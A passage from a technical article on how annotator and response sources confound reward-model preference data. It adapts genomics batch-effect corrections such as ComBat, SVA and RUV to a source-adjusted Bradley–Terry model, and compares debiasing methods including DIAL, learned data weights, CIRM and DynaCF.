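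The most useful comparison is within a column. A model trained on pool A scores 37 percentage points lower on pool B than on pool A, but no model that relies only on length can exceed 60% on pool B. Training on the wrong pool therefore accounts for 20 points of the loss, and the other 17 arise because pool B's choices are harder to predict.

While developing InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predicted the preferences of annotators outside the training data. They divided their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth, rotating through all five. Accuracy was 69.6% on the groups left out and 72.4% on annotators whose preferences were in the training data.

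The loss of 2.8 points is small, but all five groups came from one annotator pool. The company hired about 40 people through Upwork and Scale AI, selected them with a screening test, trained them for the project and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Any habit that came from this common preparation would have appeared in all five groups. The experiment therefore shows that the reward models generalised to other people in the same pool, which is weak evidence that they would generalise to another vendor's annotators.

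Genomic predictors show why it also matters which combinations of batch and label the test contains. In two sets of breast tumours, predictors of oestrogen-receptor status (whether a tumour has receptors for the hormone) lost at most six percentage points in median accuracy when analysts trained them on one batch and tested them on another, with both kinds of tumour in each batch. The analysts also built training sets in which every receptor-negative tumour came from one batch and every receptor-positive tumour came from the other. Accuracy was then much lower for receptor-negative tumours from the second batch and receptor-positive tumours from the first, because the predictors had partly learned to recognise the batch. A test set split at random from such training data would contain neither combination.

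Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, ran held-out tests across whole preference datasets. They mainly studied weak-to-strong training, in which a larger model learns from a smaller model's labels. For comparison, they also trained larger reward models on each dataset's original labels. The table gives the accuracy of the comparison models built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

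| Training data | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

The columns are the test sets, and Anthropic Helpful is the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. The model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 18 points lower on Anthropic Helpful than on the HelpSteer3 test set. But a model trained on Anthropic Helpful reached only 72.6% there, so the change of training data accounts for about 12 of those points.

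Comparing models on the same test set can also reverse the conclusion, by showing that training on another source is not a disadvantage. Among the harmlessness datasets, a Llama model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF scored 89.3% on that dataset's test set, while one trained on RAIL, which is less than a third the size of PKU-SafeRLHF, scored 96.5% on the same test set.

Using another dataset lowered accuracy by 5.2 points, averaged over both categories and two families of models. Calculated from the reported accuracies, the average drop was 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. Replacing the original labels with the smaller model's labels lowered accuracy by a further 0.2 to 2.8 points, depending on the training method. This further drop was smallest with a method that penalises the larger model for moving its internal features too far from their starting point. The change of dataset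 thus reduced accuracy more than the weaker labels did.

Le and colleagues point out that the datasets differ in prompts, response styles and labelling rules, so these results do not isolate the effect of the annotator pool. Prompts average 565 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 162 in Anthropic Helpful, while winning responses average 389 and 56 tokens. A drop in performance on a held-out source may come from unfamiliar text, different preferences or source confounding. To distinguish these causes, the developer has to change one kind of source at a time, for example by having a new pool of annotators judge prompts and responses like those in the training data.

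### Test 6: does changing the apparent source change the score?

To test whether a trained reward model uses a particular clue to a response's source, a developer can rewrite responses in another model's style, perhaps by adding that model's usual opening and bullet points, while keeping the claims and amount of detail the same. The statistic is the average change in score, relative to the usual score gap between two responses to the same prompt. Because any rewriting might affect the score, the developer also needs a control edit of similar extent that does not imitate another source.

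For an edited prompt, the change in a single score is not enough, because a bonus for the whole prompt would cancel. If x is the original prompt, x' the edited one, and y and y' are two responses, the statistic is

[r(x', y) − r(x', y')] − [r(x, y) − r(x, y')].

Suppose y is longer than y', and the edit makes one of pool A's prompts look like one of pool B's. If the reward model has learned both pools' preferences, the result is −0.4 − 1.2 = −1.6. If it ignores clues about which pool a prompt came from, the result is zero.

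The classifier from test 1 can show whether the edit changed the apparent source. Human judges should confirm that the edit did not change the quality, since bullet points, for example, can make an answer easier to use. The test works only for clues such as phrasing and layout, which can be edited without changing the content. Turning a coding question into a medical one changes the question itself along with the clues to its source.

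A consistent change in scores is strong evidence that the reward model responds to the edited clue, but it does not show where the model learned to do so. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model can favour the style of the language model it started from. Repeating the test on a reward model trained from the same language model with different preference data would help to show whether the response comes from the language model or the preference data.

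### Test 7: is the difference larger than chance?

A permutation test reassigns the source labels at random many times and recalculates the difference each time. If 4 of 999 shuffles give a difference at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is (4 + 1) / (999 + 1), or 0.005. The same procedure can give a p-value for test 3 without assuming a chi-squared distribution.

The shuffling has to stay within each type of prompt, just as kBET should stay within each type of cell. Suppose both pools have the same taste and choose the longer answer for 77% of coding questions and 40% of medical ones. If 90% of pool A's work is coding and 90% of pool B's is medical, pool A chooses the longer answer 73% of the time overall and pool B 44%. This difference would be highly significant under an unrestricted shuffle, but shuffling within coding and within medicine would correctly show no difference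 between the pools.

If each pool judged only one type of prompt, every label within that type has the same source, so shuffling changes nothing and the test has no power. The developer should move all of an annotator's labels within a type together, because labels from the same annotator resemble one another. Moving labels in groups limits how small the p-value can be. With six weekly deliveries, three under old instructions and three under new ones, there are 20 ways to assign the weeks, so a one-sided p-value can't be below 0.05.

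A small p-value means that the labels differ by source within the chosen types. The cause could still be a finer difference in the prompts, such as harder medical questions in one pool.

### An order for the tests

The developer can start by counting how many pairs of each prompt type every source labelled, since tests 3 and 7 depend on overlap. The metadata baseline and the source-by-feature test can then be run on existing labels, using permutations to compute the p-values. If these tests find no difference and have enough data to detect one that matters, high accuracy in test 1 does not justify a correction. Reese warns that correcting for a batch when there is no significant batch effect may remove biological variation. Correcting preference data needlessly could similarly remove real preferences.

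If the labels differ, the source classifier helps predict whether the reward model will learn a compromise or separate preferences for each source. Held-out-source tests then show how much accuracy drops, and edits show which cues the trained model uses. Shared items come last only because they require new labels. If a dataset already contains them, they should come first.

When an initial count shows that source is completely confounded with another variable, testing should begin by having different sources judge the same pairs. In HelpSteer3-Preference, vendor and language coincide, so permuting vendor labels within a language would be impossible. To find out whether the vendors judge differently, a developer could ask qualified annotators from both companies to judge the same English pairs.

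## Methods of correction

If annotators from two vendors judge the same pairs differently, and the developer decides that the difference shouldn't affect the reward model, the developer has to estimate the difference and remove it. Geneticists have several established methods for removing batch effects. None works directly on preference labels, but the best known, ComBat, has a close counterpart in the Bradley–Terry model. AI researchers have separately developed corrections for reward models, mostly for length and style.

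### Batch as a covariate

The simplest method adds the batch to the statistical model as a covariate, a variable whose effect the model estimates alongside the effect of interest. Let Y_ijg be the reading for gene g in sample j of batch i. The model is

Y_ijg = α_g + X_ij β_g + γ_ig + ε_ijg.

Here α_g is the gene's overall level, X_ij describes the sample (say, 1 for a tumour and 0 for healthy tissue), and β_g is the effect of that condition. The batch term γ_ig is the amount batch i adds to readings of gene g, and ε_ijg is random error.

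Suppose a gene's true level is 5 in healthy tissue and 6 in tumours, and batch 1 adds 2 to every reading. Batch 1 contains eight tumours and two healthy samples, while batch 2 contains two tumours and eight healthy samples. The tumours then average 7.6 and the healthy samples 5.4, a difference of 2.2. The model with a batch term estimates the difference within each batch, which is 1. If batch 1 contained only tumours and batch 2 only healthy samples, the model could not separate the tumour effect β_g from the batch effect γ_ig.

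### ComBat

With only a few samples in each batch, separate estimates of γ_ig for thousands of genes are unreliable. Johnson, Li and Rabinovic designed ComBat in 2007 for this situation, because earlier methods needed more than 25 samples per batch, as Boston University's *‘Combatting’ Batch Effects When Combining Batches of Gene Expression Microarray Data* explains. ComBat uses a location-and-scale model, in which a batch can change both the average and the spread of a gene's readings:

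Y_ijg = α_g + X_ij β_g + γ_ig + δ_ig ε_ijg.

A δ_ig of 1.25 means that readings of gene g vary 25% more in batch i than they otherwise would. The correction has four steps:

1. Fit α_g, β_g and γ_ig for each gene, with the batch terms constrained to average zero across all samples. Subtract the gene's overall level and the effect of the sample's condition from each reading, then divide by the gene's standard deviation σ_g. The result, Z_ijg, puts all genes on one scale.
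2. Calculate the mean and variance of Z for each gene in each batch. For each batch, fit a normal distribution to the means of all the genes and an inverse gamma distribution (a skewed distribution for positive numbers) to their variances.
3. Move each gene's estimates towards what is typical for the batch, to obtain γ*_ig and δ*_ig. This is called shrinkage.
4. Subtract γ*_ig from Z_ijg, divide by δ*_ig, and convert the result back to the original scale, restoring the gene's level and the effect of the condition.

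Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes, because it estimates the distribution of likely batch effects from the data themselves. If τ is the spread of the batch's effects across genes and SE is the standard error of one gene's estimate, the estimate keeps a share

τ² / (τ² + SE²)

of its distance from the batch's average. Suppose that a batch's effects average 0.5 with a spread of 0.5, and one gene's estimate is 1.5. With a standard error of 0.5, ComBat moves it halfway, to 1.0. With a standard error of 0.1, it moves only to 1.46.

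Walker, Liao and colleagues (2008), in *Empirical Bayes accomodation of batch-effects in microarray data*, applied ComBat to a badly confounded comparison. One laboratory had measured blood from teenagers with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and another had measured blood from healthy teenagers. The only link between their batches was a pooled reference sample that both had measured. Before correction, 85 genes appeared to differ between the two laboratories' readings of this sample, and after correction none did. This is weaker evidence for the method than it appears, because the correction was derived from those same readings.

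Their simulations are better evidence because the true differences were known. In each, 600 genes truly differed more than twofold between patients and controls. When batch effects hid these differences, they found 265 of the 600 in the uncorrected data and 528 in the corrected data, with 70 false positives. When batch effects exaggerated the differences, correction reduced the false positives from 189 to 45, but 128 real differences went undetected.

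Zhang, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Alternative empirical Bayes models for adjusting for batch effects in genomic studies*, added two options to ComBat. The mean-only version leaves out the scale term δ_ig, for cases where batches should differ in spread, such as when one comes from a uniform cell experiment and another from a varied group of patients. The reference version adjusts every batch to match one trusted batch. Corrected values then stay the same when a new batch is added, whereas ordinary ComBat adjusts to an average across batches, which changes with each addition.

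### Surrogate variable analysis

ComBat requires a record of which batch each sample belonged to. Surrogate variable analysis (SVA) is for cases where nobody recorded the relevant difference. *Systematic review of genome-wide gene expression studies of bipolar disorder* describes its three steps. First, the analyst removes the effect of the variable of interest, such as disease, from every gene's readings. The analyst then finds groups of genes whose remaining readings still rise and fall together. Finally, the analyst constructs a surrogate variable from each group, with one value per sample, to stand in for the unknown cause.

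Singular value decomposition finds these patterns by breaking a table of numbers into a few strong patterns across its rows and columns. If 300 genes have high readings in the same 12 samples, and disease doesn't explain it, those samples probably have something else in common.

*Multicohort analysis unveils axon guidance pathways linking small for gestational age* applied SVA to umbilical cord blood. Delivery wards can rarely record exactly how long labour lasted or how long a sample waited before processing, and both can change the readings. The study added the surrogate variables to its statistical model as covariates.

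SVA doesn't identify the cause of a pattern, so it can also remove real biological differences that the analyst didn't know about, as *Blind estimation and correction of microarray batch effect* warns.

ComBat and SVA can also complement each other. Hornung, Boulesteix and Causeur (2016), in *Combining location-and-scale batch effect adjustment with data cleaning by latent factor adjustment*, corrected two batches of data from 20 alcoholics and 19 healthy people. After ComBat, the batches had nearly the same centre on a plot of the first two principal components, but their points still formed different shapes. Batches can differ in how genes vary together, and ComBat doesn't correct that because it adjusts one gene at a time. Their method also searches for hidden factors within each batch, and after this correction the two batches overlapped closely.

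### Removing unwanted variation

Methods called RUV, for "remove unwanted variation", rely on negative control genes. *Correcting gene expression data* gives the model as

Y = Xβ + Wα + ε,

where Y is the table of readings, X contains the factors of interest and W the unwanted factors, which may be unrecorded. The analyst has to estimate W along with its effects, α. For the control genes β should be zero, so any strong pattern in their readings must come from W. The analyst estimates W from these genes and then removes its effect from all the others.

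Few genes are perfect controls, so *Removing unwanted variation from large-scale RNA sequencing data with PRPS* keeps a set of controls if using it improves the corrected data on several measures. It chooses the number of unwanted factors the same way, by trying a range of values. RUV-III, the version that Molania and colleagues used for their lung cancer data, also uses the differences between technical replicates.

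Another version relies only on replicates and can treat every gene as a control. *How data analysis affects power, reproducibility and biological insight of RNA-seq studies* notes that this version removes only variation that is observable within groups of replicates, so it fails if batch and biology are perfectly confounded.

### How a 2026 paper defines the problem

In October 2026 Harrar and Shaham (2026), in *Revisiting batch effect correction*, argued that many correction methods lack a clear definition of what they should recover. They write a measurement as

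X = f(S, T),

where S is the biological state, T is the batch, and f is an unknown function that loses no information. The goal is to recover S, or to calculate what the same sample would have looked like in another batch.

Harrar and Shaham use three neural networks. An encoder turns the measurement into a code, a decoder reconstructs the measurement from the code and the batch label, and a discriminator predicts the batch from the code alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the encoder if the discriminator predicts correctly. They prove that if reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the batch, the code contains as much information as S.

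The proof assumes that S and T are independent, so it does not cover confounded data. If one batch contains most of the tumours, a code that reveals nothing about the batch must lose some information about cancer. To handle populations that occur in only one batch, the practical version first sorts cells into clusters, and requires the code to be independent of the batch only within clusters that contain cells from several batches. By analogy, a developer correcting HelpSteer3-Preference would exempt the multilingual prompts, because only one vendor judged them.

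Harrar and Shaham also define a measure of label disagreement across batches. It takes a measurement from one batch, draws two labels for it, one as each batch would assign it, and averages the loss between them. Applied to preference labels, it would also count ordinary disagreement within each pool, so a developer would need to subtract that before attributing the rest to the source.

### Why preference labels need a different model

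ComBat would correct a pool's labels by subtracting the pool's average. But if each label records whether the left-hand response won, and the interface randomises the order of the responses, every pool averages about 50%, so there would be no difference between averages to remove, even if the pools had opposite tastes.

The developer could instead record whether the longer response won. The pool averages would then be 0.77 and 0.40, but subtracting them would turn a win into 0.23 in one pool and 0.60 in the other, and neither number represents a choice between two responses. The scale correction fails too, because the variance of a yes-or-no label is determined by its average. SVA and RUV would lack the thousands of readings per sample they rely on.

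Converting the responses into numerical features and running ComBat on those would not help either. The correction would make texts from different sources more alike on average, but it would not change the labels that record which response won. If one vendor judged only Korean prompts, the correction would mostly remove information about the language and leave the vendor's preferences in the labels.

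### A source-adjusted Bradley–Terry model

The source terms therefore have to go inside the model of the choice. The following is a derivation from ComBat and the Bradley–Terry model, not a tested method. For a label from source s, let P be the probability that response y beats y', and write

logit P = k_s [r(x, y) − r(x, y')] + b_s · (f(y) − f(y')).

Here logit P is the log-odds, r is the reward model's score, and f(y) lists measured features of a response, such as length and number of headings. The source's taste, b_s, now contains one weight per feature and corresponds to γ_ig in ComBat. The annotators' ability, k_s, corresponds roughly to 1/δ_ig, since noisier labels make k_s smaller.

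The developer fits r, k_s and b_s together, then drops k_s and b_s and scores new responses with r alone. This works only if the averages of b_s and k_s across sources are fixed. When every k_s is 1, adding 1 to every source's weight for length and subtracting length from r leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the labels cannot determine the average of b_s. Constraining that average to zero solves the problem, as a similar constraint does in ComBat. The average of k_s must be fixed because doubling every k_s and halving r also leaves the probabilities unchanged.

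Suppose both pools have k_s = 1 and judge a random share of the same prompts. Pool A's total weight for length is +1.2 and pool B's is −0.4. The model splits these into a shared weight of +0.4 in r and source terms of +0.8 and −0.8. With enough labels, the weight in r stays at +0.4 whether pool A supplied 70% of the labels or 30%. Ordinary training would give a weight of +0.66 at 70% and +0.05 at 30%.

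This removes the influence of how many labels each vendor delivered, but +0.4 still reflects a policy choice to count the pools equally. If only 30% of users shared pool A's taste, the developer could weight the constraint accordingly, and r's weight would be 0.3 × 1.2 − 0.7 × 0.4 = +0.08. The developer could also follow the reference-batch version of ComBat and set b_s to zero for one trusted pool. If that were pool A, r would keep the full +1.2. As in genomics, a fixed reference keeps the result from changing when new sources are added. A third pool with a weight of +1.0 would raise r's weight from +0.4 to +0.6 if the pools counted equally, but would leave it at +1.2 if pool A were the reference.

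### Shrinking the source terms

A source with few labels can appear to have a strong taste by chance. The developer therefore needs to shrink the source terms towards zero, and can do so by adding a penalty of b_s² / (2τ²) to the loss for each source and feature. This amounts to expecting the terms to be centred on zero with a standard deviation of τ. ComBat shrinks a gene's estimate towards the batch's average effect, but here zero is the natural target because it means the source has no special taste.

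If b is the estimate without a penalty, the shrunken estimate is approximately

b* = b · τ² / (τ² + SE²).

The table applies this to an estimate of 1.0 with τ = 0.5. The number of labels is based on the assumptions that the feature is only whether a response is the longer one and that the longer response wins 73% of the time.

| Labels from the source | Standard error | Share of the estimate kept | Source term after shrinkage |
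|---|---|---|---|
| About 5 | 1.0 | 20% | 0.20 |
| About 20 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.50 |
| About 80 | 0.25 | 80% | 0.80 |
| About 500 | 0.1 | 96% | 0.96 |

ComBat can estimate the spread of batch effects from thousands of genes. A developer with three pools and ten features would have only 30 source terms, so the estimate of τ would be rough. It may be better to choose τ by testing which value best predicts held-out labels.

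The model has a weakness that ComBat lacks. The score r depends on the prompt, so if the pool can be predicted from the prompt, r can fit each pool's preferences. If pool and subject are completely confounded, r could account for the entire difference between pools. Shrinkage makes this problem more likely because it penalises b_s but not r. Assigning prompts to pools at random prevents it.

The equation also suggests counterparts for the other two genomics methods, RUV and SVA, both also untested. In place of RUV's control genes, a developer could use control pairs, in which independent judges consider the two answers equally good. For these pairs, r(x, y) − r(x, y') should be zero, so any consistent choice between the answers must come from b_s. For SVA, a developer could have many annotators judge the same pairs, subtract the reward model's predictions from their choices, and look for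 groups of annotators whose residuals vary together. Such a group might share a training session or an interface that nobody had recorded.

### Training on one domain to judge another

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) introduces DIAL, a method for training reward models to ignore differences between datasets. It starts with preference pairs from one domain, such as English questions, and unlabelled text from another, such as Korean questions. A domain is any collection with its own kind of text.

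DIAL adds a reward output and a critic output to a language model. The reward is trained on the labelled pairs in the usual way. The critic learns to make its average output differ as much as possible between the two domains, within a limit on how sharply that output can change. This difference estimates the Wasserstein distance, the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Training changes the language model's internal features to shrink the difference, while the reward loss keeps preferred and rejected responses distinguishable. The design resembles Harrar and Shaham's encoder and discriminator, and also the Adversarial model that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested on HH-RLHF.

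Wu and Choudhury tested the method on Gemma-2b, a model with about two billion parameters. Higher numbers in the table are better, and the last column shows the result of training on labels from the target domain.

| Transfer | Measure | Labelled domain only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | Accuracy | 0.621 | 0.661 | 0.66 |
| Clean text to noisy internet text | Accuracy | 0.671 | 0.703 | 0.73 |
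| 10 safety examples to the full dataset | Accuracy | 0.845 | 0.920 | 1.00 |
| Fragments of arguments to full essays | Rank correlation | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

The results for languages are less directly relevant to HelpSteer3-Preference than they look, because the Korean, Thai and Chinese data were machine translations of Reddit questions and answers, labelled with the original Reddit votes. The preferences were therefore identical in every language. The clean and noisy texts were also versions of the same posts. Only the essays had a separate set of human judgements, and DIAL closed just a small part of the gap there.

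DIAL guarantees in theory that the error in the new domain is at most the error in the labelled domain plus a multiple of the Wasserstein distance between the two domains. But the proof assumes that one true reward applies in both. If two annotator pools want different things, making their data indistinguishable won't make one pool's labels correct for the other.

A separate test for shortcuts asked reward models to pick the odd one out of five foods, four from one category and one from another. A model trained only on lists of mostly fruit could succeed by picking the item that is not a fruit, but this rule does not work on lists of mostly vegetables. Reward models trained on one category often scored no better on another than the 20% expected from guessing. DIAL learned the intended rule from unlabelled lists in the new category.

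Aligning features across domains can still fail when the domains mirror each other. Suppose the labelled lists contain fruit with one vegetable, and the new lists contain vegetables with one fruit. Wu and Choudhury warn that the model could align the features of fruit with those of vegetables and keep the rule "not a fruit". They suggest more varied target data as a remedy.

### Learning how much each label should count

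A developer who has a small set of trusted labels can use them to decide which other labels to rely on. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, every training pair has a weight that multiplies its loss. The method trains a reward model on the weighted data, measures its loss on the trusted set, and calculates how that loss would have changed if each weight had been slightly higher. It then adjusts the weights and repeats these steps. The calculation works backwards through training, and the researchers call its result a metagradient.

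The main experiment used Arena's human comparisons as training data and 6,796 pairs on mathematics, science and coding from other datasets as the trusted set. Learned weights reduced the loss on separate test pairs from 0.6631 to 0.5572. Always predicting 50% gives a loss of 0.693, so the unweighted model was only slightly better than guessing. The weights raised the typical probability that the model gave to the recorded choice from about 52% to 57%.

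The method also helped with mixed sources. Adding 110,000 labels from Gemini 3 Flash to 45,000 human labels without weights gave a worse result than the human labels alone, but the weighted mixture was better than either source by itself. When the researchers added data from suspected bots, learned weights restored performance in almost every mixture.

Calculating a weight for every pair takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also trained a simple rule that predicts the weight from the text of the prompt and responses. Weights learned with a model of half a billion parameters also improved models of up to 7 billion parameters. The rule worked on new training pairs as well.

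The trusted set can contain something other than preferences. In another experiment, the researchers chose weights that made the reward model's average scores rank response-generating models in the same order as human votes did. Across nine held-out sets of models, the median rank correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.95. This corrects the average score for each response origin, but it doesn't show whether the reward model judges individual answers by quality or by style.

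Weights change the influence of a source without changing what its labels mean. In the length example, with 700 labels from pool A and 300 from pool B, giving each pool A label 18% of the weight of a pool B label would lower the learned reward for length from +0.66 to +0.05. The method's result would depend on the trusted set. If a single vendor had labelled that set, the method could give more weight to training pairs that agree with that vendor's habits.

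### Removing a direction from the features

Other methods leave the training data unchanged and correct the reward model afterwards. One is mechanistic reward shaping, by Fein and colleagues. To find how a reward model's features represent answer length, they collected pairs of correct answers to maths questions, with one concise and one padded answer to the same question in each pair. They averaged the features of the concise answers and those of the padded answers, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference, rescaled to unit norm, is a direction p that represents verbosity.

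If h is the list of features for a new response, the correction is

h_corrected = h − (p · h) p.

This removes the part of h that lies along p. For example, if h = (3, 4) and p = (1, 0), the corrected features are (0, 4). When the score is a weighted sum of these final features, the correction is equivalent to removing the part of the weight vector that lies along p.

For DeBERTa, an older reward model that favoured long answers, the correction reduced the rank correlation between score and length from 0.611 to 0.067 on RewardBench 2. On the maths questions, the newer reward models sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one, and the correction reduced that bias too. Among 64 responses to the same prompt, it lowered the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.10 to 0.04 across the five reward models. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1%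 to 69.3%.

The method also worked for a bias against expressions of uncertainty and, in some models, for a preference for answers in certain positions. It did not work for sycophancy. Whenever it reduced agreement with users' wrong suggestions, it also had a drawback, such as reducing agreement with their correct ones.

Of the biases Fein and colleagues studied, model style is the closest to rewarding response origin, so their result on it matters most for source confounding. They classify it, like sycophancy, as a bias that can't be removed using a single direction, because it is mixed up with the content of the answer and varies with the prompt.

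### Correcting for named style features

CIRM edits individual neurons in the reward model. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) chose five features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text, and words repeated from the prompt. They used 500 examples to find the neurons whose activity correlated most strongly with each feature. Whenever the reward model scores a response, CIRM sets those neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, to their median values, so the two responses in a pair no longer differ in them.

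DynaCF acts during training. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, used fixed rules to rewrite the winning response in each pair, changing its formatting, wordiness or tone while keeping its content. As training proceeds, the method measures how much these rewrites change the score gap between the winner and the loser. The pair's weight is

w = max(0.1, 1 − s),

where s is the average change in the gap plus a penalty for rewrites that make the winner score below the loser. If two rewrites change the gap by 0.3 and 0.5 without reversing it, s is 0.4 and the pair counts 60% as much as usual.

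Both teams tested their methods on RM-Bench, where random guessing scores 50%. The better answer has the more polished style in the Easy part, and the worse answer does in the Hard part. The table includes two simpler corrections that Shinoda and colleagues used for comparison. One subtracts a fixed amount from the score for each character, and the other estimates how scores vary with length and subtracts that effect.

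| Correction | Reward model | Easy: before / after | Hard: before / after | Overall: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaCF | Qwen3-4B | 91.3 / 91.1 | 41.3 / 50.0 | 69.0 / 73.1 |
| DynaCF | Qwen3-8B | 90.3 / 90.4 | 49.8 / 54.4 | 72.2 / 74.2 |
| CIRM | GRM | 86.7 / 86.2 | 45.7 / 47.6 | 68.0 / 68.6 |
| CIRM | FsfairX | 88.4 / 89.0 | 49.8 / 49.0 | 71.3 / 71.2 |
| Length penalty | FsfairX | 88.4 / 82.4 | 49.8 / 59.6 | 71.3 / 73.0 |
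| Length regression | FsfairX | 88.4 / 59.6 | 49.8 / 80.1 | 71.3 / 71.3 |

DynaCF improved the Hard results without losing much on the Easy ones, though the smaller model only reached the level of guessing. Calculating the weights just once, before training, reduced accuracy on the Hard part to 38.5%, below that of ordinary training. An untrained reward model hasn't learned any shortcuts, so its scores can't be used to identify which pairs encourage them.

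CIRM's effects on this benchmark were small and mixed. It did better when Shinoda and colleagues used the corrected reward models to choose training data for language models. With GRM, a Llama model's length-controlled win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark rose from 37.5% to 41.9%. For a Gemma model it rose only from 58.8% to 59.2%, and the score on another benchmark fell slightly. The paper's tables don't fully support its claim that the method is free of trade-offs.

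### Matching the method to the problem

The methods differ in what a developer must already have, and in which kind of source confounding they could reduce.

| Method | What the developer needs | What it could correct | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-adjusted Bradley–Terry model | The source of each label, named features, overlap | Source-specific taste and noise | Nothing yet |
| DIAL | Labels from one domain, unlabelled text from another | Cues that predict winning in only one domain | Translated, noisy and longer texts; food categories |
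| Learned data weights | A small trusted set | Noisy sources, or sources with the wrong instructions or taste | Bots, AI labels, specialist subjects |
| Mechanistic reward shaping | Pairs of texts that differ in a named bias | Simple habits of a response origin, such as length | Length, uncertainty, position |
| CIRM | Named features that software can measure | Simple habits of a response origin | Five style features |
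| DynaCF | Rules for rewriting style | Simple habits of a response origin | Formatting, wordiness, tone |

The last three methods target style biases, whatever their source. They could help if a reward model has learned to favour one model's bullet points, but not if it relies on a feature that nobody thought to specify. They also can't separate the preferences of two annotator pools. DynaCF's reward models, for example, were trained on HelpSteer3 preferences, and rewriting a response doesn't change which vendor judged it.

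Learned data weights are the best-supported method for mixed sources, but they require a trusted set. If the sources followed different instructions and the developer wants to keep both objectives, a mixture reward model would be more suitable than any method in the table.

Of the six methods, only the source-adjusted model uses the pool's name to handle two pools with opposite length preferences, and it is also the only one that has not been tested experimentally. A developer could start testing it with artificial labels by taking pairs with known quality scores, generating choices for two imaginary pools with length weights of +1.2 and −0.4, and checking whether r recovers the weight of +0.4. Repeating the test with progressively less overlap between the pools' prompts would show when the correction stops working.

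## How correction can go wrong

Geneticists have found that correcting for batch effects can create false results or remove true ones. Researchers have not yet looked for these errors in preference data, so the examples below about annotator pools and vendors are predictions based on the genomics results and the Bradley–Terry model.

### False confidence

Many geneticists subtract the estimated batch effects from their data, then analyse the result as if it had come from a single batch. If the batches contain different proportions of patients and healthy people, giving every batch the same average would also shrink the real difference between the two groups. Analysts therefore often tell the software which group each sample belongs to, so that it estimates batch and group effects together and removes only the batch effects. Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch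 effects while retaining group differences*, showed that this approach can make group differences look much more certain than they are.

Suppose batch 1 contains five treated samples and one control, and batch 2 contains one treated sample and five controls. Any estimate of the batch effect will be slightly wrong. If it is 0.3 too high for batch 1, the correction lowers all six samples in that batch by 0.3 too much. The average of the treated samples falls by 0.25 and that of the controls by only 0.05, so the difference between the groups shifts by 0.2. An ordinary test then assumes the 12 corrected values are independent, even though samples in the same batch share an error.

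To measure the damage, Nygaard and colleagues calculate an effective sample size. If batch i contains n_iA samples from one group and n_iB from the other, it contributes

ν_i = 1 / (1/n_iA + 1/n_iB).

Each batch contributes 5/6, for a total of 1.67. An analyst who ignores the batches applies the same formula to six treated samples and six controls and gets 3. The variance of the estimated difference is therefore 1.8 times what the analyst thinks it is. A larger study doesn't solve the problem, because the ratio is still 1.8 with 1,200 samples in the same proportions.

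Nygaard and colleagues reanalyzed a published experiment that compared cells treated with a multiple sclerosis drug or a generic version. The 45 samples were spread very unevenly over 17 chips. After correction with ComBat, 2,011 genes appeared to differ between the drugs. When the team left the data uncorrected and included the chip in the statistical test, only 11 did. In a second dataset, with better balanced batches, the same change reduced the number of significant readings from 1,003 to 377.

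A redesigned experiment gives more direct evidence that such findings can be false. *Adjusting for Batch Effects in DNA Methylation Microarray Data, a Lesson Learned* (Price and Robinson, 2018) describes a study of DNA methylation, a chemical modification of DNA, in lean and obese men. The researchers had put the two groups on separate chips, and found 25,650 differences before using ComBat and 94,191 afterwards. When they repeated the measurements with both groups spread evenly across the chips, they found none, with or without correction. In Price and Robinson's own data from 30 placentas, two comparisons that showed no significant differences before correction showed 9,612 and 19,214 afterwards.

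A balanced design may not prevent false findings if there are many batches and few samples. In *Simulating ComBat*, Zindler, Frieling and colleagues (2020) applied ComBat to random numbers, which contain no real differences. They used 48 samples and corrected for six chips and eight rows. On average, about 109,000 of 758,289 sites appeared to differ in an unbalanced design, and about 3,200 did in a balanced one. Adding samples and chips nearly eliminated the false findings in the balanced design but increased them in the unbalanced one.

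Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), a team that includes one of ComBat's creators, proposed a remedy in *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction on gene expression estimation*. They calculate how strongly the correction makes samples correlated, which depends on how the groups are distributed across batches, and use these correlations in the final test. In a simulation with 2,000 real differences among 20,000 genes, ordinary ComBat led to 3,264 reported differences, of which 39% were false. The new method led to 2,001, of which 4% were false, and missed only 52 more real differences than ordinary ComBat. In the drug comparison, it left no significant genes. The method was too cautious when batches differed greatly in spread, and the team recommends ordinary ComBat in those cases.

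The same mistake is possible with preference labels. Suppose two pools supply 2,000 labels, and each pool does 90% of its work in its own subject, medicine or coding. The developer estimates each pool's preference for length, treats those estimates as exact, and tests whether people want different lengths in the two subjects. The test would give a standard error of about 0.09 when the correct figure is 0.15, so a difference of 0.2 would wrongly appear statistically significant. The table shows the actual false positive rate of such a test when the intended rate is 5%.

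| Work in own subject / other subject | Variance understated by a factor of | Predicted false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 1.0 | 5% |
| 70% / 30% | 1.2 | 7% |
| 80% / 20% | 1.6 | 12% |
| 90% / 10% | 2.8 | 24% |
| 95% / 5% | 5.3 | 39% |

Partial overlap reduces precision. Correcting in two steps doesn't restore the precision, but it hides the loss. The source-adjusted Bradley–Terry model avoids hiding it if the developer estimates the source terms and the reward together and takes the standard errors from that joint fit.

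### A correction that writes the answer into the data

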